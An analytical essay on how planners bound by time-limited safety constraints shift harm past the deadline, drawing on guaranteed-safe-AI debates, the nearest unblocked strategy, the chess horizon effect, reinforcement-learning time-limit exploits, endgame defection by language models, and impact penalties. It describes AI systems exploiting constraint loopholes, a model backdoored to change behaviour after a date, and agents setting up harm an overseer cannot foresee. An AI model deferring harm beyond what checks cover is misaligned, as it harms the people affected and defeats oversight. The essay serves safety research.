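# How planners bound by time-limited constraints can defer harm past the deadline

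## Planners whose constraints expire

A planner is a procedure that searches through possible plans and returns the one that scores best on some goal. Route-finding software is a planner whose plans are routes and whose goal is a short journey. A builder working out the cheapest way to do a job does much the same thing by hand. The search usually has a constraint, a condition a plan must meet for its score to count, such as avoiding toll roads or making sure the building stays up. Much research on AI safety uses the same setup, with a goal that describes what the system is for and a constraint that rules out harm.

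Many constraints expire. A warranty may last a year, and a mathematical proof about a control program may cover only its next thousand steps. A plan can satisfy such a constraint and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent, as long as the harm comes after the constraint expires.

### "No harm before the deadline" and "no harm"

Suppose a builder has to replace a flat roof for a fixed fee and has promised the customer that it won't leak for twelve months. The builder can do the job in three ways (the figures are invented).

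| Method | Cost to the builder | First leak |
|---|---|---|
| Thin felt | £4,000 | month 8 |
| Light membrane with a sealant that perishes | £6,000 | month 30 |
| Heavy membrane with welded seams | £9,000 | none in the life of the building |

If the builder promises nothing, the cheapest plan is the felt. The twelve-month promise rules out the felt and leaves the light membrane as the best plan. An undated promise of "no leak" would also rule out the light membrane, and the builder would have to spend the £9,000. A customer who mistakes the dated promise for the undated one finds out when the leak starts in month 30.

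Let h(p, t) be 1 if plan p causes harm at time t, and 0 if it doesn't. The dated constraint requires h(p, t) = 0 for every t up to some moment T, while the undated one requires it for every t. Any plan that meets the undated constraint therefore meets the dated one, but some plans meet only the dated one. So a planner under the dated constraint has at least as many plans to choose from and always scores at least as well. If it scores strictly better, its plan must do harm after T, because a planner under the undated constraint could also have chosen any plan that never does harm. The builder's saving of £3,000 is a gain of this sort.

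The word "causes" matters in that definition because harm here always means harm that would not have happened without the plan. If a gale in month 40 would have torn off any roof, the builder's choice of membrane didn't cause that damage.

### Two horizons, and deferral

The constraint horizon, T, is the last moment at which harm counts under the planner's constraint. The objective horizon is the last moment at which anything counts toward the planner's own goal. For the builder, T is month 12, and the objective horizon is the day the customer's final payment clears, perhaps in month 2. Deferral means meeting a time-limited constraint with a plan whose harm comes after T, as with the light membrane.

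A time-limited constraint applies to when the harm occurs, but the act that causes the harm can come much earlier. A builder might finish a roof in the first week of a one-year warranty, and an inspector could check for leaks every day of that year and find none, even if the roof leaks afterward. The constraint could instead count as harm any state that must lead to a leak, though whether that works depends on how far ahead the inspector can look.

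Either of the two horizons can be the shorter one. When the objective horizon is shorter, as with the builder, late harm is a by-product. The leak can happen without the builder wanting it or even thinking about it, because neither the goal nor the constraint counts it. A leak in month 30 has zero weight in the calculation, and so does a dry ceiling in month 30. The builder also has no preference for the leaky method itself. If the price of welded seams fell to £5,900, the same search under the same warranty would choose the sound roof.

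The problem is worse when the objective covers a longer period than the constraint. Suppose the builder also runs a repair business and keeps one set of accounts for both over five years. The objective then includes the income from a repair in month 30, but the constraint no longer covers the leak that made the repair necessary. The builder, who was indifferent to late harm before, now profits from it, so a search for the most profitable plan will tend to favor methods that fail after the constraint expires.

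### Guaranteed safe AI

Time-limited constraints matter for AI partly because some researchers want to prove things about AI systems, and proofs need a scope. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, David Dalrymple and fourteen others, describes a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees. The approaches share three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects or behaviours are acceptable. A world model describes the system's environment mathematically, including uncertainty about it. A verifier supplies a proof, or a comparable assurance that others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

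Skalse (2024), a co-author, announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in a post with the same title. The post treats reward functions as only one kind of safety specification. A specification can simply forbid the system to do something, for example to copy itself to outside computers or change its own source code. The world model is needed because most useful specifications concern outcomes, which nobody can check from the system's outputs alone. The strongest assurance the verifier can give is a proof that the system meets the specification, and a weaker one is an upper limit on the probability that the system violates it.

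In the terms above, the specification is the constraint, and the process that produces the system is the search. A time limit can enter through the specification, if it covers only a certain period, or through the world model, if it predicts only up to a certain date. According to Skalse, the world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. How far ahead the model predicts can be treated as one kind of detail. If the specification covers only the next month, a model of the next month can be enough, and a guarantee based on the two covers nothing later.

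### Why anyone would let a constraint end

Proofs are harder to obtain over long periods. Dalrymple, who posts as davidad and is a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has described part of the difficulty in forum comments. The real world has a continuum of possible states, so a verifier has to group them into a finite number of cells. Finer cells give tighter bounds on the probability of failure but take more computing time. A sound bound may still be too loose to justify confidence in the proposed system, in which case the system stays in the box and the work has produced nothing usable. The looseness tends to build up with each step the model takes forward, so more systems pass when T is nearer.

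Predictions also get worse the further ahead they reach. A model of a pumping station may be excellent for next week and close to worthless for the politics of the town in ten years, and a guarantee relative to a wrong model doesn't guarantee much. One reader of the announcement raised this worry about the framework in general. A reply suggested monitoring the environment for signs that the model is wrong while the system runs and, if they appear, moving the system to a safe mode where people can disable it. That seems sensible, but it protects people only while the system is running and somebody is watching, so it does little about damage that the system set up last month and that appears next year.

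A time limit can also curb ambition. The essay *chaining the evil genie why outer ai safety is probably easy* argues for a related kind of limit, on amount. A system with access to a paperclip factory and the goal of building exactly one paperclip has no use for world domination, however capable it is, because the factory can already make the paperclip. A time limit removes a different incentive. If a goal counts nothing after Friday, the system has no reason to gather resources for use after Friday, though it may still have a reason to gather them very fast before Friday. davidad relies on this in his idea of a shutdown timer, where no term in the system's reward depends on what happens after the timer runs out. His plan in *A list of core AI safety problems* is similarly modest. It would specify the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water,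 to give humanity more time.

Time limits are also an appealing remedy for lock-in, where a system keeps the world on one path because it is the only path the system can certify as safe.

These reasons don't all support the same limit. The effort of proof and the declining accuracy of predictions are reasons for a short constraint horizon. The argument about ambition supports a short objective horizon, which is compatible with a very long constraint horizon T. For example, a builder could have no interest in anything after month 2 but be bound by a promise that covers the life of the building. People use "time-bounded" for both limits, and the confusion matters in the exchange that follows.

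### The exchange on time-bounded utility functions

In a comment on the announcement, Joe Collman wrote that he had seen no plausible case for a safety specification that was both sufficient and achievable (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). If the system instead acted conservatively across a range of candidate specifications, he expected it to be paralyzed, either doing nothing or keeping the world locked into some least-harmful path. That path would be far from good, because the candidates describe what is safe but not what is desirable.

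davidad answered that doing nothing was the likeliest failure. He thought that some ambitious jobs could avoid it, and gave the example of robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly altering existing structures, and that talk to people only through a tightly structured script. Lock-in he regarded as a danger only if the framework ended up handling causality or decision theory differently from how he hoped. His preferred safeguard compares two spreads of outcomes. One is what the world model predicts when the system acts. The other is what the model predicts when one simply filters for the futures in which the goal happens to be met. The planner's score falls as the two move apart.

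To see why that would discourage lock-in, take the goal of clean water for a town. Among the futures in which the town gets clean water, the mayor might be any of several people. A plan that secures the water and also fixes who is mayor for the next fifty years departs from that spread, and loses score for it. So a system would have to leave alone whatever the goal doesn't require it to settle. In case this failed, davidad proposed time-bounded utility functions as a fail-safe. (A utility function is the rule that assigns scores to outcomes, in other words the planner's goal.)

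Collman replied that any specification leaves out many things people want to be highly likely, and that a planner that loses score for securing anything extra will not secure those either. He then asked, noting that he hadn't thought about it in any detail, whether time-bounded utility functions don't also remove any guarantee that outcomes beyond the bound are acceptable.

None of the thread's eight comments answers Collman. The answer depends on whether the time limit applies to the system's goal or to its safety constraint. If a separate specification provides the guarantee, bounding the utility function leaves it intact and only removes the system's stake in later events. But Collman worried that a demanding safety condition would itself push the system to lock the world in place, because an unchanging world is easier to certify. If so, a planner with a short-lived goal and a permanent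 constraint would still need a plan that satisfies the constraint permanently, and freezing the world might be the only such plan it can verify. The fail-safe would then help only if the constraint also expired, and Collman is right that there would be no guarantee after that.

The pressure towards lock-in largely goes away if the constraint counts only harm that the system itself causes, because a plan of modest actions can then satisfy it permanently without controlling anything. This is the careful treatment of causality that davidad originally hoped for. The fail-safe exists for cases where that treatment goes wrong, which is also when using it has the greatest drawbacks.

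Even a strict risk threshold can allow a planner to defer harm past the deadline. davidad's example of a reasonable threshold was one catastrophic event per millennium. Spread evenly, that allows a system running for a week about a one in 52,000 chance of catastrophe. If the verifier applies this allowance only to the week itself, a plan that makes a catastrophe certain on day eight passes with a measured risk of zero. Meeting the threshold during the week limits long-run risk only if the risk arrives evenly, and a planner affects when it arrives.

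The Open Agency Architecture, an earlier name for davidad's safety programme, offers a partial answer. Its top-level agents run for a matter of days, and human operators then use fresh information and a newer world model to decide whether to redeploy them. This deals well with a system that is slowly drifting towards trouble, but less well with deferred harm. The operators are choosing what the next run will do, starting from the situation the last run left behind, and by then it may be too late to prevent some harms.

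Deferral takes three forms. A delayed trigger is an action before T that sets up a single harmful event after T. In accumulation, many small effects, each within the rules, together cross a harmful level after T. A commitment is an obligation the planner takes on before T that falls due after T.

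## Why a search barred from early harm turns to late harm

A twelve-month promise led the builder to choose a roof that leaks in month 30. Writers on AI safety have explained in general why searches behave this way, and their explanation applies to deadlines with little adjustment.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. Suppose a decision procedure ranks plan X highest, and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude X. The top-ranked plan may then be X′, the plan most like X that the penalty fails to cover, because a plan that closely resembles X will often score well for the same reason X did.

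His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. It starts by telling jokes and organising files. With more computing power it can consider more plans, and it begins planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice and heavily penalise this, so the AI switches to cocaine. After they penalise every drug on the official schedule, it plans to invent one that isn't listed. Later patches push it towards building a separate machine to administer the heroin, paying people to do it, and running an advertising campaign so that the public takes heroin voluntarily. Each patch works until the range of available plans grows again. By the end the AI is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it finds that it can alter people's brains so that they produce opiates on their own.

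The argument has three preconditions. First, the system must choose plans by their consequences, or run some other search in which a neighbour of a blocked plan can meet the same criterion that the blocked plan met. Second, the domain must be so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square plays the same role. Third, the designers must lack an exact statement of what they value in the domain. Chess programmers have one, because the rules define a won position, so they don't need an endless series of patches to specify which final positions are good.

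Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from people. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often adopt the closest practice that the wording still permits, though he concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post on the same problem, gives the example of Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program that generated strategies for a naval war game. When the game's rules were changed to block a strategy, the program several times found a nearby one that the new rules allowed.

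### The same argument with a date in it

If a constraint forbids harm only until step T, delaying the harm past T is enough to make a forbidden plan permitted. If T is 30 and a plan does harm at step 5, the most similar permitted plan may use the same method to do the same damage at step 31.

The programmers who penalised heroin didn't know which drug the AI would turn to next. Whoever writes a time-limited constraint knows exactly where the gap is, because it starts at T. But a planner can exploit that gap from the beginning if its available plans include some means of delay, whereas Yudkowsky's AI needs a wider range of plans before each new misbehaviour.

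The argument for deferral rests on four claims:

1. The planner picks the highest-scoring plan that its constraint permits.
2. Some harmful plan scores higher than every harmless one.
3. If that plan does its harm by T, the planner also has a version whose harm comes after T.
4. The delayed version still scores higher than every harmless plan.

Together, these four claims guarantee that the planner will cause harm after T. It can't choose a harmless plan, because the delayed version is better than every harmless plan, and it can't choose a plan that does harm by T, because the constraint forbids it. It might not choose that particular delayed version, since another harmful plan could be even better.

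Harmful plans often score highest because care takes time and money. But a program that sorts files may have nothing to gain from any harmful plan, and then a constraint that expires works as well as one that doesn't. A planner's incentive to defer harm past the deadline depends on how much it stands to gain. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on penalties for large side effects, argues more generally that the more a perfect penalty would hamper an AI, the more incentive the AI has to look for loopholes in an imperfect one.

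Whether a delayed version of a harm exists depends on the domain. Some harms happen immediately or not at all, such as a lorry driver hitting somebody while running a red light to save a minute. Others, such as the damage from bad pipework or false accounts, can take years to happen. A planner that keeps running after T can simply carry out the forbidden plan at step T + 1. A planner that stops at T needs something that keeps working without it, which a richer domain is more likely to contain.

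The other two claims need more attention. One concerns the price of delay, and the other concerns how thoroughly real systems search.

### What delay costs

The delay cost is the value the planner gives up by making a harm arrive later. Let V be the value of the harmful plan at its natural date, C the cost of delaying its harm until after T, and B the value of the best harmless plan. The planner defers when

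V − C > B.

Suppose a shortcut is worth 100 and does harm at step 5, while the best harmless plan is worth 80. Each step of delay reduces the shortcut's value by 0.5, and the constraint forbids harm through step T = 30. The earliest permitted step for the harm is 31, a delay of 26 steps that reduces the shortcut's value by 13, to 87. This is still more than 80, so the planner defers the harm. The table shows its choice for several values of T.

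| T | Best permitted plan | Value | Step at which harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Shortcut, unchanged | 100 | 5 |
| 5 | Shortcut, 1 step late | 99.5 | 6 |
| 30 | Shortcut, 26 steps late | 87 | 31 |
| 43 | Shortcut, 39 steps late | 80.5 | 44 |
| 45 | Harmless plan | 80 | none |

At T = 44 the two plans tie at 80, so the harmless plan wins outright only from T = 45. In general, if the harm would naturally come at step s and each step of delay costs c, the planner defers as long as

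T < s − 1 + (V − B)/c.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 4 + 20/0.5 = 44. Besides lengthening T, a designer can lower this limit. If each step of delay reduced a plan's value by 1 instead of 0.5, the limit would fall to 24, and T = 30 would be long enough. Raising the value of the best harmless plan from 80 to 90 would also lower the limit to 24, so making the safe method easier to carry out may achieve as much as doubling the effort of proof.

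The formula also shows how a T that was long enough can become too short. Suppose a better planner finds a way to delay harm that lowers the plan's value by 0.25 a step. The limit rises to 84, and at T = 45 the delayed shortcut is worth 89.75. The constraint and the goal are the same, but the planner has a wider range of plans, which is also what defeats each patch in the heroin story.

Now suppose that delay lowers the shortcut's value by a fixed 13, however long it lasts. The shortcut is worth 87 whether T is 30, 300 or 3,000,000, so no T is long enough to prevent deferral. A fixed penalty is realistic, since setting a clock for next year takes about as much work as setting it for next week. The same is true if the penalty rises for a while and then levels off below 20. A longer T eliminates deferral only if the penalty for delay eventually exceeds V − B.

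How much a planner loses by delaying harm depends largely on when it collects its gain. If the gain arrives together with the harm, delaying the harm also delays the gain, and each extra step adds a chance that something will go wrong first. If the gain comes early, the planner may lose almost nothing by delaying the harm. The roofer has the customer's money by month 2 and keeps the same profit whether or not somebody spots the bad seams in month 20.

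### Neglect and displacement

Late harm can arise through neglect or displacement. In neglect, the planner ignores whatever happens after the deadline T, and a harm that would have come late anyway goes ahead. In displacement, the constraint delays a harm until after T that would otherwise have come earlier. We can tell the two apart by changing T and checking whether the date of the harm changes too.

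In the worked example, the same planner with the same plans passes from neglect to displacement as T grows. For any T up to 4, the harm comes at step 5 and the constraint has no effect on it, which is neglect. From T = 5 to T = 43, the harm always comes one step after T, which is displacement. A designer who sees a harm just beyond T and extends the constraint to cover it may therefore find that the harm has moved.

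A constraint that only delays harm can still be better than no constraint. Without one, the harm comes at step 5. With T = 30, people have 26 more steps to notice the harm and prevent it, if it can still be prevented. The constraint makes things worse when the delayed harm is larger or harder to spot than the original.

A planner with few options moves the harm in jumps, so a test that compares only two constraint lengths can miss the effect. The builder's roof leaks in month 8 without a promise, and in month 30 under any promise of between 8 and 29 months. An inspector who compared a 12-month promise with a 24-month one would see a leak in month 30 both times and might conclude that the promise had no effect. The test should therefore include a run with no constraint. It should also keep the objective horizon fixed, because if that changes along with the constraint horizon, nobody can tell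 which of them moved the harm.

### The horizon effect in chess

Chess programs have long pushed losses past the point where their search stops. Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist, named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and worked through examples in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). The programs of the time couldn't search to the end of a game, so they looked ahead a fixed number of plies (a ply is one player's turn), usually played out any captures then available, and scored the resulting position, largely by counting pieces. Any loss after that position didn't affect the score.

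The simplest case is a chess program that looks one ply ahead and does not check for captures. It takes a rook with its queen because material is then even, and the opponent takes the queen on the next turn. The program neglected the opponent's reply, and searching one more ply fixes the error.

Berliner's main example is harder to fix. Black is about to trap White's bishop with a pawn and then capture it. A program playing White searches three plies. It first tries retreating the bishop, but Black advances the pawn and the bishop is doomed. It then tries pushing a pawn to threaten a knight. Black has to take that pawn, and White then retreats the bishop, which uses up the three plies. Black has no immediate capture that wins the bishop, so the program scores the bishop as saved and one pawn as lost. A bishop is usually counted as worth about three pawns, so this looks better than losing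 the bishop.

On the next move the threat is still there, and the program looks for something else to give up. It may well trade a rook for a bishop to delay the threat by another turn. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Richard Greenblatt's chess program, the best known of the 1960s, partly remedied this by extending any promising new line another two plies to check that it still looked good. This catches a threat that takes one move to carry out but misses one that takes two or more. Berliner concluded that the horizon effect "can not be dealt with adequately by merely shifting the horizon". He proposed examining the final positions by the same rules as the rest of the search, so that quiet threats would count as well as captures. He also suggested keeping a description of every bad consequence met during the search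 and looking for each one again at the end. That idea would work outside chess. A checker who knows that the undelayed shortcut does harm at step 5 can look for the same harm later in the permitted version.

In 1992, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still listed the effect as an unresolved defect of chess programs, in a passage quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki.

Chess differs from the expiring constraint because the bishop's loss counts in the real game. The program is therefore making a mistake by the standard of its own goal, and the mistake shows up a move or two later. A planner whose constraint ends at T loses nothing when the harm arrives. Chess programmers had a strong reason to fix the fault because their programs kept losing games, but a deferred harm usually falls on someone other than the planner.

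### Agents that learn under a time limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually in episodes of fixed length. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) examines how this limit affects the behaviour agents learn. The agents were simple by current standards, which makes the effect easy to see.

The Last Moment problem has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. If an episode lasts 10 steps, an agent that jumps at step 1 ends with a total of −8, one that jumps at step 9 ends with 0, and one that jumps at step 10 ends with 1. The best policy is to stay in A for nine steps and jump on the tenth. If the episode lasts 50 steps, the best policy is to jump on the fiftieth.

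The penalty in state B works like a constraint that expires with the episode. Without it, an agent with any preference for early reward would jump at once. If it lasted forever, an agent that gave enough weight to the future would never jump. Because the penalty ends at the time limit, it displaces the jump to the last possible step, and changing the limit changes when the agent jumps.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, provides a more physical example. In episodes of 300 steps, an agent that could see how much time remained learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end, gaining a little distance in what Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. An agent that couldn't see the remaining time didn't learn the dive. The timing shows that the agent was using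 the limit, but the same limit ends both the goal and any loss from falling, so the experiment can't separate the two horizons. The dive is probably best described as a result of the short objective.

A time limit can also bring risk forward. In another of their problems, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars earns a reward only by reaching an exit in time. Waiting moves the car forward one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 80% but has a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit, and that the other 10% of overtaking attempts leave it where it was. With two steps left, waiting first gives a 90% chance of success and overtaking first gives 88%. With one step left, overtaking gives 80% and waiting gives 50%. The best policy takes more risk near the deadline because a crash then forfeits fewer remaining chances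 to reach the exit.

Pardo and colleagues also showed that training with a short time limit needn't produce short-sighted behaviour. Many learning methods estimate the value of a state as the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, r + γv(s′). Implementations commonly drop the second term when the time limit arrives, as if no further reward could follow. Pardo and colleagues instead keep it, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. An agent trained this way on 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

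So the damage came from assigning zero value to everything after the time limit, and the short episodes did little harm by themselves. The equivalent fix for a constrained planner would be to judge the state at T by what is likely to follow. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping depends on reliable predictions, which agents get by exploring widely. A robot can learn what a bad position looks like by falling over thousands of times in simulation, but few people would want a planner to learn about catastrophes that way.

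### Language models near a known end

These results come from systems designed to maximise an explicit quantity, so they don't settle whether AI systems built on language models also look for the best permitted plan. Games with a known last round provide some evidence. In these games, the threat of retaliation restrains a selfish player until the last round, when there is no later round in which to retaliate. The threat therefore acts as a constraint that ends one round before the game does.

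*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish player should defect in round 10. Knowing that, the other player has no reason to cooperate in round 9, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, extends back to round 1. People mostly don't follow it all the way, and typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds.

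Models differed widely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round 9, but cooperated 0.0% of the time in round 10. Its recorded reasoning also shifted from trust and reputation to strategy and defection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated at the start and still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, so it had almost no cooperation to lose at the end of the game.

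Gemini's pattern looks like displacement, since the model defects in the first round that nobody can punish. As Affonso suggests, Claude's pattern may reflect a value that holds whether or not anybody can retaliate, but he adds that the model may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. The difference would matter to anyone relying on Claude's cooperation. If Claude cooperates only because it hasn't worked out the endgame, a successor that has might defect.

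Other work supports this for some models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation among three older models collapsed in the final rounds of a ten-round game. In a two-player game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent defected slightly in round 9 and in the final round played its exact best response, the move that earns most against the other player's. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), players did not know that games lasted 15 rounds, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. The studies used different models and prompts, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a player that does not know when a game ends cannot time its defection to the end.

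*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports the experiment closest to an expiring constraint. Its agents make withdrawals over eight periods and have a reason to hold back as long as future periods remain. In the last period, agents built on a Claude model withdrew 17.7 units more than their mid-game average, and agents built on Meta's Llama withdrew 9.2 units more than theirs. When the stakes persisted into the last period, the jump fell to 6.0 for Claude and to a statistically insignificant 0.6 for Llama. Extending the constraint over the final period thus removed about two-thirds of Claude's jump. The analysis is exploratory, and its margins of error are too narrow because they ignore how agents in the same group influence each other.

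Some lapses near the end may come from habit rather than calculation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players paid into a shared pool over ten rounds. Each started with 40 units, and if the pool fell short of 120, everyone lost their savings with some probability p. If all six pay 2 units a round, the pool reaches exactly 120, so one missed payment in round 10 leaves it at 118. In mixed groups, one agent's shortfall in the final round often did make an otherwise successful group fail. But skipping a payment that the group needs is usually a bad bet even for a selfish player, who gives up a certain 20 units for a 1 − p chance of keeping 22. That is better on average only if p is below 1 in 11. Most of the five production models that played contributed about the same amount at every level of risk above zero, so a last-round lapse by one of them may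 be closer to a habit than to a plan.

Smaller models may not change their behaviour when the end is near. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters still contributed its usual amount in a round that the prompt identified as the last, at all but one setting of the parameter that controls randomness. The study attributes last-round defection in larger models to abilities that may appear only above that size. If that is right, the deferral argument describes small models less well than it will describe their larger successors.

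Long business simulations give mixed evidence. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days and graded them on their final cash. Only three models finished with more than the million dollars they started with, and none matched a simple rule-based program, which suggests that most were poor at planning towards a distant date. In *CEO Arena* (2026), agents built on OpenAI's Astra and Sol models finished with an average of over $600,000 in cash and less than $1,400 in stock. Selling off nearly all the stock makes sense if a firm is about to close, but would be disastrous if it had to keep operating. The study didn't test a different end date, so it can't show whether the agents would have changed the timing of the sell-off to match.

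Current agents respond to stated deadlines. According to *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 reads its time limit early in a run and paces its work to fit, and changing only the stated limit changes how it works. This shows that it can plan around a deadline, which deferring harm requires, though the tasks did not reward pushing harm past the deadline.

### Christiano's objection

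Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, commented beneath Yudkowsky's article that people were unlikely to build the kind of system it describes. He thought a design that maximises some goal and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties was "totally doomed". He argued that people who want something they can't define explicitly have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He saw the nearest unblocked strategy as one of many reasons to abandon the approach, and he expected reasonable researchers to work on designs that were either workable or wrong for subtler reasons. He wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed.

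Yudkowsky suggested that the disagreement might be about whether the advanced systems that matter will choose by consequences, or maximise anything over a rich space of options. He thought they would. He expected Christiano to answer that approval agents don't, because they take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly, without pursuing an outcome of their own. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would end up maximising too, once somebody worked out the architecture in more detail. He also promised to edit the article to say that the problem arises from consequentialism, or from limited maximising, in rich domains where nobody can write down values accurately.

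Christiano's objection is weaker against deadlines than against a list of banned drugs. A careful designer would avoid such a list because it is an obvious patch, but may still set a deadline because proofs get harder and predictions get worse as T grows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes something very different from a patched happiness maximiser, but its specifications could still expire.

Approval agents have the same problem if they search hard. Suppose an overseer can foresee the results of a plan for 30 steps. A shortcut that does harm at step 31 looks harmless to the overseer and better than the plan worth 80, so the overseer rates it higher. An agent that picks the best-rated plan out of millions will tend to find such shortcuts, and the limit of the overseer's foresight then plays the same role as T. An agent that compares a handful of ordinary plans will seldom find one. I think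 the danger depends more on how many plans the system compares than on whether anybody wrote down a penalty.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* raises the possibility that an AI could learn from enough patches to infer the others that people would want. A system that had seen penalties for heroin and cocaine might work out that an unlisted drug is no better. A deadline T makes this inference harder, because every penalty for a harm before T fits both "never do this" and "don't do this before T". To teach the difference, somebody has to penalise a harm that comes after T, either by foreseeing it or by waiting until it happens.

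## Delayed triggers and penalties for delayed effects

A delayed trigger is one action before the deadline T that sets up one harmful event after it. This should be the easiest form of deferral to foresee, but the world can look normal at T, and the planner may have stopped by then.

Suppose a constraint forbids breaking a vase up to step T = 30, and a planner gains a little by getting the vase out of its way. At step 28 it puts the vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it off the end in four steps. The vase is still whole at step 30, halfway along the belt, and breaks at step 32. The harm comes from a process already running at T, and anyone who can see the belt and knows its speed can work out when the vase will fall.

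The planner could instead stand the vase on the floor behind a closed door at step 25, so that it breaks when somebody opens the door. Nothing moves until then, and the break has no fixed date. If somebody opens the door with probability 1% at each step, the chance of a break in the five steps up to T is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A verifier that tolerates a 5% risk would pass the plan, although the vase has a better than 99% chance of breaking within 500 steps after T.

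Before switching itself off, the planner could also schedule a sweeping robot to clean the room at step 40. A check at step 30 would find the vase intact on the floor and the cleaning scheduled. The process that acts after the planner stops might be a machine, a program or another agent. A sweeping robot can respond to what it finds, so predicting the damage requires predicting the robot's behavior as well as the state of the room.

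The delayed event can also be a change in a model's own behaviour. Researchers have trained language models to behave one way until their input suggests that a certain date has passed, and another way afterwards.

### Impact penalties

The fullest attempt to make planners account for such events is the impact penalty, which lowers an agent's score when its actions change the world more than its task requires. Its designers don't have to list the possible harms in advance. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed at the AI company DeepMind, the agent receives

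r − β · d(s, s′)

at each step. Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has reached, and s′ is a baseline state to compare it with. The function d measures how far s falls short of s′, and β sets how much that matters. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so an agent may break eggs to make an omelette, which a ban on irreversible change would forbid. It should still walk round a vase that stands on the shortest path.

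Krakovna and colleagues define d as the average, over all possible states x, of how much harder it is for the agent to reach x from s than from s′, counting any improvement as zero. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable.

How late harms are penalized depends on the baseline. If the baseline s′ is the starting state, the agent loses score even for changes it didn't cause. In a toy sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it. Comparing instead with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted fixes this, but can lead the agent to undo its own good work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent keeps losing score for the intact vase until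 it puts it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. To avoid it, they compare each action with doing nothing at that step, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline.

The stepwise baseline removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, but by itself it misses delayed triggers. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline state, and the agent could still lift it off the belt, so there is almost no penalty. When the vase breaks, the baseline branches from a state in which the vase was already on the belt, so it breaks there too, and the agent is never penalized for the damage. With the baseline in which the agent never acted, the agent would be penalized as soon as the vase broke, but only if it was still running and collecting a score.

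### Inaction rollouts

Krakovna and colleagues address this with inaction rollouts. After each action, a model of the environment runs forward twice with the agent doing nothing, once from the state the action produced and once from the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead. The vase breaks two steps into the first run and stays whole in the second, so the agent is penalized for the break when it puts the vase down.

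The rollouts produce a series of states, and Krakovna and colleagues compare all of them, with less weight on later ones. For each state x, the rollout value of s is

RV(s) = (1 − γ)(V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …),

where sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing from s, V(sₖ) is how easily the agent could reach x from there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty then uses the difference in RV between the two runs instead of the difference in V between the two current states. If the environment is deterministic, a program can compute the sum recursively:

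RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) + γRV(I(s)),

where I(s) is the state that follows s when the agent does nothing for one step.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on small grid environments, training each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaging over 20 random seeds. When the task was to rescue a vase, agents left it off the belt under every penalty that combined the stepwise baseline with rollouts, but put it back under many penalties that used the never-acted baseline. So the combination gives an agent no new reason to break the vase. But the task rewarded agents for taking the vase off the belt and never for putting one on, so the result doesn't show that rollouts deter an agent from causing a delayed break that would benefit it.

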